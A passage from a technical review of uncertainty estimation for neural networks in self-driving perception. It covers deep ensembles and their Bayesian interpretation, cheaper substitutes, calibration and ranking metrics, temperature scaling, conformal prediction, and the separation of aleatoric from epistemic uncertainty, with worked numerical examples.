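An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in single networks, and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion from a broader comparison that included 137 CIFAR-10 and 78 ImageNet networks. Performance on ordinary images predicted performance on shifted images, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. If that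 trend holds, a larger network that matches an ensemble on ordinary images should also match it on shifted ones. Both results can be right if the doubled networks were still worse than the ensemble on ordinary images.

Abe and colleagues also examined whether disagreement among the networks reveals a shift. The networks disagreed more on shifted images, but each network's own uncertainty was also higher on those images. Among images with the same average individual uncertainty, the networks disagreed about equally on familiar and shifted ones. Their disagreement therefore gave little information about shift beyond what the individual outputs provided.

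Disagreement does measure how much averaging helps. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and for any ensemble

$$\text{mean score of the members} - \text{score of the average} = \text{variance of the members' predictions}$$

Suppose that in a two-class problem, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18, and the difference of 0.08 equals the variance of the two predictions, summed over both classes.

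The shifted images in these tests still belonged to classes the networks had learned, so the results do not show how ensembles respond to an object from a class they were not trained on, such as a rickshaw. But for changes such as blur or fog, the results weaken the case for running five networks just to measure their disagreement.

### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and averages only because the data have not yet identified it. In their view, an ensemble combines models into a stronger one, which can help even if none of the individual models is correct.

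Wilson and Izmailov reply that this contrast does not apply to deep ensembles. All the members have the same architecture and fit the same data, so their predictions should converge as data accumulate, as they would under the posterior. They also argue that the goal is an accurate predictive average, which does not require faithful samples from the posterior. A second setting of the weights that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing to the average, so a few networks from different regions of weight space can improve it more than many from one region. Citing Gustafsson and colleagues, *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that one can view the members' weights as samples from an approximate posterior.

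The objections concern how training picks these "samples". *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) describes the members as peaks of the posterior rather than samples from it, except in linear models. According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025), different starting points may lead to the same peak, and the peaks may differ greatly in probability although the ensemble weights them equally. An ensemble also ignores the variation around each peak. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, but that variants designed to converge perform no better.

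In the linear model with wheels and windows, how much the ensemble members disagree depends on how they are trained. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, and gradient descent on the squared error changes only that sum. If the starting weights are drawn from the prior, each member keeps the initial difference between its weights, and the members disagree about a rickshaw as much as samples from the exact posterior would. Weight decay removes this disagreement by pulling all members to the same solution. Anchored ensembles, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits to Pearce and colleagues, instead pull each member towards its own random draw from the prior.

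| Input | Variance: exact posterior | Ensemble without weight decay | Ensemble with weight decay | Anchored ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels and windows (familiar) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Wheels, no windows (a rickshaw) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A deep network's training loss has many minima, so weight decay doesn't make all ensemble members identical. But their disagreement can still depend on training choices unrelated to the data.

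In HMC experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, the ensemble came closer to HMC than variational inference did, but HMC was the least robust method on corrupted images. A close resemblance to the posterior therefore cannot explain why ensembles do well on such images.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend the Bayesian reading of ensembles with a proof. Empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. If the prior can take any form, one of the best choices puts all its probability on the ensemble's members, provided that each fits the training data as well as any network could. Since the members all fit equally well, the posterior equals the prior, and the ensemble's average is an exact Bayesian average. However, the theorem also applies to a prior that puts all its probability on one such network,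 which would have no epistemic uncertainty, so being Bayesian in this sense does not guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, take a frequentist approach, which studies how much predictions would vary if one collected new data and trained again. They imitate new data by randomly reweighting the training examples, and train several networks with different random seeds on each reweighted version. Let $p_{d,s}$ be the prediction from version $d$ and seed $s$, $\bar p_d$ the average over seeds, and $\bar p$ the average over everything. The disagreement splits into two parts:

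$$\underbrace{H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_d[H(\bar p_d)]}_{\text{variation from data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_d\big[H(\bar p_d) - \mathbb{E}_s[H(p_{d,s})]\big]}_{\text{variation from training randomness}}$$

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so the ensemble can measure only the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from training randomness. In the experiments, this part was larger than the variation from data, which on average was 11% as large on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on a set of 900 skin images. The ensembles' estimates were between 84% and 98% of the training part and ranked the test inputs in almost the same order as it did.

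On the skin images, the ensemble's estimate was 84% of the training part but only about half of the total. Rare road users might be more like the skin images than like CIFAR-10, but Jain and Bates did not test driving data. They proved that their total approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset grows, under assumptions they admit are doubtful for deep networks. They also suggest that adding ensemble members may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. That advice fits random variation between training runs, which averaging can reduce, but if none of the networks has trained on a rickshaw, adding more of them does not supply the missing examples.

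### What an ensemble costs on a car

If one pass through a network takes 30 milliseconds, running an ensemble of five networks in sequence takes 150. At 50 km/h, the extra 120 milliseconds mean the car travels about 1.7 metres further before it can react.

Parallel hardware can remove most of that delay. With five processors, or one with enough spare capacity, the result arrives when the slowest member finishes, after little more than 30 milliseconds. The car still has to store five sets of weights and do five times as much computation, which takes energy and capacity away from other tasks. MC dropout with five passes needs as much computation but only one set of weights.

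Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025), in *OCCUQ*, measured the time and memory these methods need on a network that uses six cameras to label half-metre blocks of space around a car. A single pass took 0.42 seconds and 7.1 GB of memory. An ensemble of five took 2.11 seconds and 35.5 GB, while five dropout passes took the same time but only 7.1 GB. A car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres in 2.11 seconds. Even the single pass is slow for driving, but the fivefold increases show why researchers look for substitutes.

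### Substitutes that keep several predictions

The substitutes save different things, and only some of them place a distribution over weights.

| Method | Computation per input | Bayesian? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared backbone | One backbone pass, several small heads | Disputed, as for deep ensembles |
| Packed ensemble | One pass | Disputed, as for deep ensembles |
| Mixture of experts | Whole experts or selected parts, plus a gate | Not in its usual form |
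| Last-layer Laplace | One pass, plus samples of the last layer | Yes, but only for the last layer |
| Converted BNN | Several passes | Loosely, since training does not fit the noise to the posterior |
| Feature density | One pass, plus a density calculation | No |
| Evidential network | One pass | It has a distribution over outputs, not weights |

An ensemble with a shared backbone computes the early layers once and passes the result to several separately initialised heads. If the backbone takes 25 of the 30 milliseconds, running five heads in sequence takes 50 milliseconds in total, compared with 150 for five full networks. The heads' predictions can differ only in how they use the features the backbone has kept, so this design has the same weakness as late dropout.

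A packed ensemble divides the channels of each layer into groups that do not exchange information, so one pass runs several small networks side by side. A layer with $C$ input and $C$ output channels has about $C^2$ connections. Doubling the layer's width and splitting it into four groups gives each group $C/2$ channels, so the total is $4 \times (C/2)^2 = C^2$, the same as before, but each member is only half as wide as the original network. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that includes this method and several related ones.

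An ensemble that needs fewer resources in use can take longer to train. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one weight matrix, which each member rescales with its own small vectors. *Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR images took 17.2 hours, compared with 6.8 hours for a deep ensemble and 1.7 for a single network.

A mixture of experts combines networks that have learned different parts of a task, using a gating network to weight each expert according to the input. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin et al., 2025) uses one expert for urban roads and one for highways. If the urban expert gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.8, the highway expert gives it 0.2, and the gate weights them 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.74. The experts' disagreement can serve as an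 uncertainty estimate, but it reflects their specialisation as well as the model's ignorance. The highway expert, for example, may disagree only because it was trained on few cyclists. This version also runs both experts in full, so it needs as much computation as an ensemble of two. Other mixtures save time by running only selected parts of a network.

The entropy of the gate's weights is another possible signal, since it is high when no expert has a clearly larger weight than the others. In tests by Pavlitska and colleagues, this entropy was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The gate has to divide its weight among the available experts, just as softmax has to divide probability among the listed classes, so a large weight on one expert does not mean that any expert suits the scene.

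### Adding a distribution to a trained network

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network with weights $\hat w$ and places a Gaussian around them. Its covariance comes from the curvature of the log-posterior:

$$\Sigma = \left[-\nabla^2 \log p(w \mid D)\right]^{-1}_{w = \hat w}$$

Where the posterior falls off steeply, the data determine the weights well and the variance is small. In the one-weight model, the curvature is $N + 1$ and the variance is exactly $1/(N+1)$. The curvature matrix for a whole network would be far too large, but one for the last layer alone can be manageable and can include the correlations that a factorised Gaussian leaves out. The method adds little delay and doesn't require retraining the earlier layers. However, it covers only one region of weight space and treats the features as certain. Franchi and colleagues point out that signs of distribution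 shift often appear in low-level features, which a last-layer method cannot access directly.

Their own method adds randomness throughout the network. Most image networks have normalisation layers, which standardise a signal $h$ and then rescale it with learned values $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The conversion multiplies $\gamma$ by a random factor:

$$\frac{h - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma} \cdot \gamma\,(1 + \varepsilon) + \beta, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

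A few rounds of further training then adjust only $\gamma$ and $\beta$. To get more variety, Franchi and colleagues make several converted copies and give some classes extra weight in each copy's loss. Conversion is quick, with a total training time of 2.0 hours in the comparison above. But inference is slow, because three copies with three noise samples each require nine passes, which take 270 milliseconds at 30 milliseconds per pass. The copies were also less diverse than separately trained networks.

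This method is only weakly Bayesian. Training optimises a single setting of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ and does not maximise the ELBO. The noise has a standard deviation as large as $\gamma$ regardless of the amount of data, so Osband's objection to a fixed dropout rate applies here too.

### Estimating uncertainty in a single pass

Feature density does not compare predictions at all. It measures how common an input's internal representation is among those of the training data. Heidrich and colleagues run the trained network over the training set, collect the features $z$ just before the output layer, and fit one Gaussian per class. The density of a new input is

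$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. This increased the time per pass only from 0.42 to 0.45 seconds, and it detected corrupted camera images better than the ensemble of five did.

The method works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. If the network maps a rickshaw to the features of a small van, the density will be high and the rickshaw will appear familiar. Designers therefore try to keep distances between features roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

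$$C_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; C_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper bound stops trivial changes in the input from producing large differences in the features. Heidrich and colleagues enforce the upper bound in the last part of the network by limiting the size of its weights. For the rest, they assume that the existing architecture preserves differences well enough. Even when this assumption holds, the density only gives a planner a score for deciding whether to trust a prediction, not alternative predictions to plan for.

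An evidential network does output a distribution over possible predictions. Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, apply the idea to the future positions of road users. For each coordinate, the network outputs four numbers: the expected position $\gamma$, and $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe how uncertain its mean and variance are. The two uncertainties follow directly:

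$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{(\alpha - 1)\,\nu}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 2$ and $\nu = 4$, the aleatoric variance is 1 m² and the epistemic variance is 0.25 m². For the choice between paths, such as turning or going straight, the network outputs a positive number for each. The pairs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each path a probability of 0.5, but the larger numbers represent much more evidence for those odds.

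The network learns these numbers from a loss that penalises strong evidence for wrong predictions. This loss is computed only on training data, which cannot include labels for how uncertain the network should be about unseen kinds of traffic. On an unfamiliar scene, a single network therefore extrapolates both the epistemic variance and the predicted path, and the variance can be wrong for the same reasons as the path.

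## How is the quality of an uncertainty estimate measured?

No dataset comes with the correct uncertainty for each image, so researchers test uncertainty estimates indirectly. They can check how well calibrated the stated confidence is, whether the most uncertain predictions are the ones that are wrong, and whether unfamiliar inputs receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other two.

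### Calibration

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, a well-calibrated network gets about 80 right. The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used to show that newer networks were badly overconfident. One sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$, one compares the average confidence with the share of correct predictions, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

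$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, labels 600 pixels with confidence 0.95 and gets 90% of them right. It labels another 400 with confidence 0.70 and gets 60% right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Overall, 780 of these 1,000 pixels are correct. A second network that gives the same labels but states a confidence of 0.78 for every pixel has an ECE of zero. Its confidence is useless for finding any of the 220 errors. Ovadia and colleagues explain that ECE allows such empty solutions because it is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a measure whose best expected value goes to the true probabilities. The Brier score is one, and so is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p$ where $p$ is the probability given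 to the correct class. For two classes, the scores are as follows (lower is better):

| Stated confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.486 | 0.311 |
| Always 0.78 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.343 |

The first network does better on both proper scores. Splitting the Brier score into its parts shows why. Poor calibration worsens the network's score by 0.011, but separating easier pixels from harder ones improves it by 0.043.

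NLL penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If a network lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001, its NLL for that pixel doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while its Brier score only rises from 1.96 to 2.00. Ovadia and colleagues warn that NLL can overemphasise such extreme probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

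### Calibration of boxes and distances

An object detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced, replaces accuracy with precision, the share of boxes in a bin that match a real object:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|D_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{precision}(D_b) - \text{conf}(D_b)\big|$$

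Here $D_b$ is the set of boxes in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total number of boxes. If 200 boxes have an average confidence of 0.8 and 150 of them match an object, the gap for that bin is 0.05. The result depends on what counts as a match. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes. Bins contain only predicted boxes, so a detector can miss many pedestrians entirely and still have a low D-ECE.

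For positions and sizes, calibration concerns intervals. If a network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, about 68% of the true values should lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The miscalibration area (MCA) repeats this check at every level $p$ between 0 and 1. With $\hat\pi(p)$ as the share of true values that fall inside the interval meant to contain a share $p$ of them,

$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 \big|\hat\pi(p) - p\big|\, dp$$

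Suppose the errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is half as large as it should be. The 68% interval then contains only 38% of the true values, and the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal is 0.20. The area is also 0.20 if every standard deviation is twice as large as it should be, so we cannot tell a dangerously overconfident network from an overcautious one by the area alone.

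### Rare and small objects

Averaging over all pixels can hide serious errors on small objects. Suppose a network labels 5,000 of the million pixels in an image as "pedestrian" with confidence 0.9, but only half of those labels are right. If all the other pixels are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, which looks excellent.

Calibration errors can also cancel when data are pooled. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) found that pooling all scans consistently gave a lower calibration error than computing it separately for each scan, because overconfidence in one scan can offset underconfidence in another. *Segmentation Re-thinking Uncertainty Estimation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) raises a similar objection for driving. Glare on a wet road may affect the predictions in only one part of an image, and measuring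 calibration over the whole dataset averages this out.

One remedy is the average calibration error (ACE), which gives every non-empty bin the same weight. *ValUES* (2024) uses it to keep background pixels from dominating. ACE and ECE can disagree. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026), one calibration method lowered the ECE on brain scans, which are mostly background, from 0.340 to 0.012 but raised the ACE from 0.096 to 0.237.

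ACE balances levels of confidence, not classes, so pedestrian pixels still share a bin with road pixels of similar confidence. *DA-Cal* (2026) computes ECE for each class and takes the plain mean, and Beemelmanns and colleagues average their detection measures over classes in the same way. With 19 classes and pixels grouped by predicted label, the pedestrians in the example contribute 0.4 / 19 = 0.021 to the mean, about ten times as much as before. However, a pedestrian whom the network labels as road still counts towards the road class, where a few thousand wrong pixels barely affect the ECE.

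### Ranking errors

A planner that can ignore or double-check only some predictions needs to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) measures how well uncertainty estimates rank predictions by their error. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced it for estimates of how each pixel moves between frames, and *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) describes it as the canonical measure for uncertainty.

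To compute AUSE, one removes the most uncertain pixels step by step and records the average error of those that remain. One then repeats this with an ideal ranking, which removes the pixels with the largest true errors first. AUSE is the area between the two curves. Suppose a network makes four depth estimates with errors of 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres. Ranked from most to least uncertain, the estimates have errors of 2, 5, 1 and 0 metres.

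| Share removed | Mean error, most uncertain first | Mean error, ideal ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 25% | 2 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 50% | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.25 metres, and a perfect ranking would give zero. (Some papers rescale the errors first, so AUSE values from different papers are not always comparable.)

AUSE depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so dividing all of them by ten would leave it unchanged. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that a network can therefore get a perfect AUSE while consistently underestimating its uncertainty. In their experiments, they trained networks to estimate depth in computer-generated scenes and tested them on real streets. As they increased the number of MC dropout passes, AUSE improved but calibration got worse.

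For segmentation, Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, proposed a measure called Patch Accuracy vs Patch Uncertainty (PAvPU). They divide the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A patch is accurate if more than half of its pixels have the right label, and uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds a threshold. PAvPU is the share of patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain:

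$$\text{PAvPU} = \frac{n_{ac} + n_{iu}}{n_{ac} + n_{au} + n_{ic} + n_{iu}}$$

The subscripts stand for accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain. Mukhoti and Gal compared an ordinary network with two dropout networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were almost the same, at 0.018, 0.016 and 0.017, so calibration alone would have given little reason to choose between them. With entropy as the uncertainty measure, the ordinary network had a PAvPU score of 0.66, and the dropout networks had scores of 0.79 and 0.80.

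PAvPU can also be misleading when most patches are accurate. Suppose 88 of 100 patches are accurate, and a network marks 8 of the accurate patches and 8 of the 12 inaccurate ones as uncertain. Its PAvPU is (80 + 8) / 100 = 0.88. A network that assigns the same labels but never marks a patch as uncertain also scores 0.88. Mukhoti and Gal therefore also report the share of inaccurate patches that are uncertain, which is 67% for the first network and zero for the second. In their results for MC dropout, switching from entropy to mutual information raised PAvPU from 0.79 to 0.83 but lowered the share of inaccurate patches marked uncertain from 90% to 67%.

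### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Calibration and ranking both require a correct answer to compare with. A network with no rickshaw class cannot classify a rickshaw correctly, so researchers test only whether its uncertainty is higher for the rickshaw than for familiar objects. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. In the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, HMC ordered 88% of random pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 0.88.

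AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a vehicle has to use a particular one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection assumes a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and gives the share of familiar inputs that also exceed it. (Some papers, including the one by Hein and colleagues, set the threshold on the familiar inputs instead.)

A false-positive rate of 5% would look good in a benchmark, but with a camera that takes ten frames a second, it means about 30 false alarms a minute. If one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 500 is real. A vehicle that braked at every alarm would be undriveable and would endanger the traffic behind it.

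The system could wait for five flagged frames in a row. That would nearly eliminate false alarms if frames were independent, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so an odd shop window may trigger dozens of alarms in succession. Waiting also delays the reaction to a real hazard by 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

A method can be well calibrated on familiar data and still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on notMNIST, a set of images of letters. Most methods made high-confidence predictions on these images, including temperature scaling, which was well calibrated on ordinary digits. Detection scores also depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose, so a high AUROC on indoor rooms is little evidence that a method will detect unfamiliar streets in another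 city.

### Temperature scaling

If a network is overconfident, one can correct its confidences after training, which researchers call post-hoc calibration. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked surprisingly well, although it adjusts only one number, the temperature $T$. It has four steps:

1. Keep the trained weights fixed and run the network on labelled images that were not in the training set.
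2. Divide every class score by $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}$$

3. Choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on these images.
4. Use the same $T$ for every later input.

If "car" scores five points above "pedestrian", a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 0.993 to 0.92. The predicted class never changes, because dividing all scores by the same positive number keeps their order. With two classes, the ranking of predictions by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling cannot improve error detection.

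On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which replaced the single temperature with a full matrix and a set of offsets, overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images and the later inputs come from the same distribution. If fog lowers the accuracy of predictions with a confidence of 0.9 from 90% to 70% without changing their class scores, the temperature and the stated confidence stay the same. Kirscher and colleagues fitted a temperature for an ensemble on clean Cityscapes images and applied it to images with artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. With temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.011 on clean images, 0.039 under mild corruption and 0.062 under strong corruption. Without it, the ECE was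 0.044, 0.046 and 0.087. Scaling therefore reduced the calibration error on corrupted images too, but left it far higher than on clean ones.

Temperature scaling can also increase confidence in wrong predictions. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures to one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The changes in ECE were small and inconsistent, but confidence in wrong predictions rose because temperatures below 1 make every prediction more extreme. Density-aware calibration is designed to avoid this problem by adjusting the correction according to how familiar each input's features are.

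### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, which works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Take some labelled objects that the network was not trained on, say 99.
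2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its correct class. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff $\hat q$. With $n$ objects and an error rate $\alpha$, this is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new object, output every class with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

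Suppose the cutoff is 0.85 and the network gives a distant figure probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "signpost". The set then contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", since both probabilities exceed 0.15 (1 − 0.85). A planner could then leave enough room for either.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new object comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds even if the network performs poorly, but the sets may then be too large to be useful. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that always listing every class would trivially meet the target.

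The 90% is an average over all objects. If 95% of objects are vehicles and 5% are pedestrians, the sets could contain the right class for 92% of the vehicles but only 52% of the pedestrians. Calibrating each class separately avoids this, but it requires enough labelled examples of the rare classes.

The counting argument needs exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration objects and the new one would not change their joint distribution. A new city can break this condition because its objects may tend to score higher than those in the calibration set. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one drive are also a poor calibration set because they show nearly the same scene. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) describes a version that gives more weight to calibration examples similar to the new input. Its guarantee contains an extra term for the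 distance between the calibration and test distributions, and that term is hard to estimate or bound.

If a network has no class for rickshaws, its conformal set for a rickshaw cannot contain the right answer. If the network gives the rickshaw a 0.99 probability of being a car, the set contains only "car", just as it would for an ordinary car in clear view.

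## Can epistemic uncertainty be separated from noise in the data?

The right response to an uncertain prediction depends on why it is uncertain. If the cause is fog or a blurred image, the car can slow down, wait for a closer view or rely more on radar. If the network was never trained on anything like the object ahead, a closer view may not help. The car should then keep a wide margin or call for remote help, and its engineers should collect examples of the object.

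If a fleet's software classifies noise as epistemic uncertainty, it will send thousands of blurred images to annotators, who cannot label them either. A car whose software attributes its uncertainty about an unfamiliar rickshaw to noise may keep approaching the rickshaw to get a sharper picture. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) therefore recommends choosing new training examples by their epistemic uncertainty and ignoring the aleatoric part.

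The entropy formula splits total uncertainty into expected entropy, meant to measure noise in the data, and mutual information, meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but each part may also respond to the other kind of uncertainty.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet, all built on the same pretrained 50-layer network. Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout, last-layer Laplace and evidential networks, produce a distribution over predictions, so the entropy formula applies to them. For each of these twelve, the paper ranked the test images by both expected entropy and mutual information. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet and at least 0.93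 on CIFAR-10 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some of this correlation could be real. Ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks have fewer examples to learn from, and epistemic uncertainty tends to be higher where aleatoric uncertainty is high. To estimate how much of the correlation this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues used a version of the dataset in which several people had labelled each image, and took the entropy of their labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Its rank correlation with the methods' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45.

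The true overlap may be larger, because many images have tied vote entropies, which limits any correlation with them. Even the best aleatoric scores mostly reached only 0.37 to 0.46. More convincingly, Mucsányi and colleagues paired the output of an ordinary network with a Mahalanobis detector, a feature-density method that uses several layers, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two scores. The detector was the best method at recognising corrupted images, and its score was almost unrelated to the annotators' disagreement. However, it had been trained on images with the same corruptions at the same intensity, and it was no longer the best at the next intensity. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates a similar pairing, with softmax outputs for noise and feature density for epistemic uncertainty.

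The two parts of the entropy formula move together partly because both come from the same softmax outputs. Suppose two networks compare "pedestrian" with "other object". In one scene, the raw score for "pedestrian" leads by 1 point in the first network and trails by 1 in the second. In another scene, it leads by 6 points in the first network and by 4 in the second. The gap between the networks is 2 points in both scenes, but softmax shrinks it in the second scene, where both networks are confident.

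| Lead of "pedestrian" | Outputs | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| +6 and +4 | 0.998, 0.982 | 0.08 bits | 0.005 bits |

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and argues that mutual information lacks several of them. For example, the measure should be highest when the model has learned nothing, and it should stay the same if all the predictions shift by the same amount, since their spread does not change. The following table gives an example with a very large number of networks that each output a probability of "pedestrian".

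| Outputs of the networks | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.083 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.96 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.013 |
| Spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 | 0.65 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.013 |

An even spread of predictions from 0 to 1 is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, yet the formula attributes 72% of the uncertainty to noise. Mutual information is highest when half the networks predict 0 and half predict 1, although each network treats the outcome as certain. It also rises when a spread from 0.3 to 0.7 shifts to one of the same width, from 0.6 to 1. (Wimmer and colleagues shift it only to 0.45 to 0.85 and report 0.08 bits, but the formula gives 0.043.) Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict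 between predictions more than ignorance.

Mutual information is still a reasonable guide to how much a prediction could improve with better knowledge, even if it does not measure how little the model knows. If half the networks predict a probability of 0 and half predict 1, finding out which half is right would remove all doubt about the object. With the even spread, finding the right network would still leave 0.72 bits of doubt on average.

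Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before training, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part would have to be zero, however noisy the data are. In practice, the aleatoric estimate is an average over imperfect networks, so it changes with what they have learned. When Wimmer and colleagues increased the share of CIFAR-10 used for training from 1% to 100%, the aleatoric estimate fell, although the images were no less noisy. The split also depended on the method. When they trained networks to classify rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons, the estimated increase in uncertainty was almost entirely epistemic with a Laplace approximation, while both parts increased with a deep ensemble.

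### Alternatives to the entropy formula

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measuring each class separately, and one version uses variance in place of entropy. If $p$ is a network's probability for the class and $\bar p$ is the average over networks, then

$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p\,(1 - p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w[p]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

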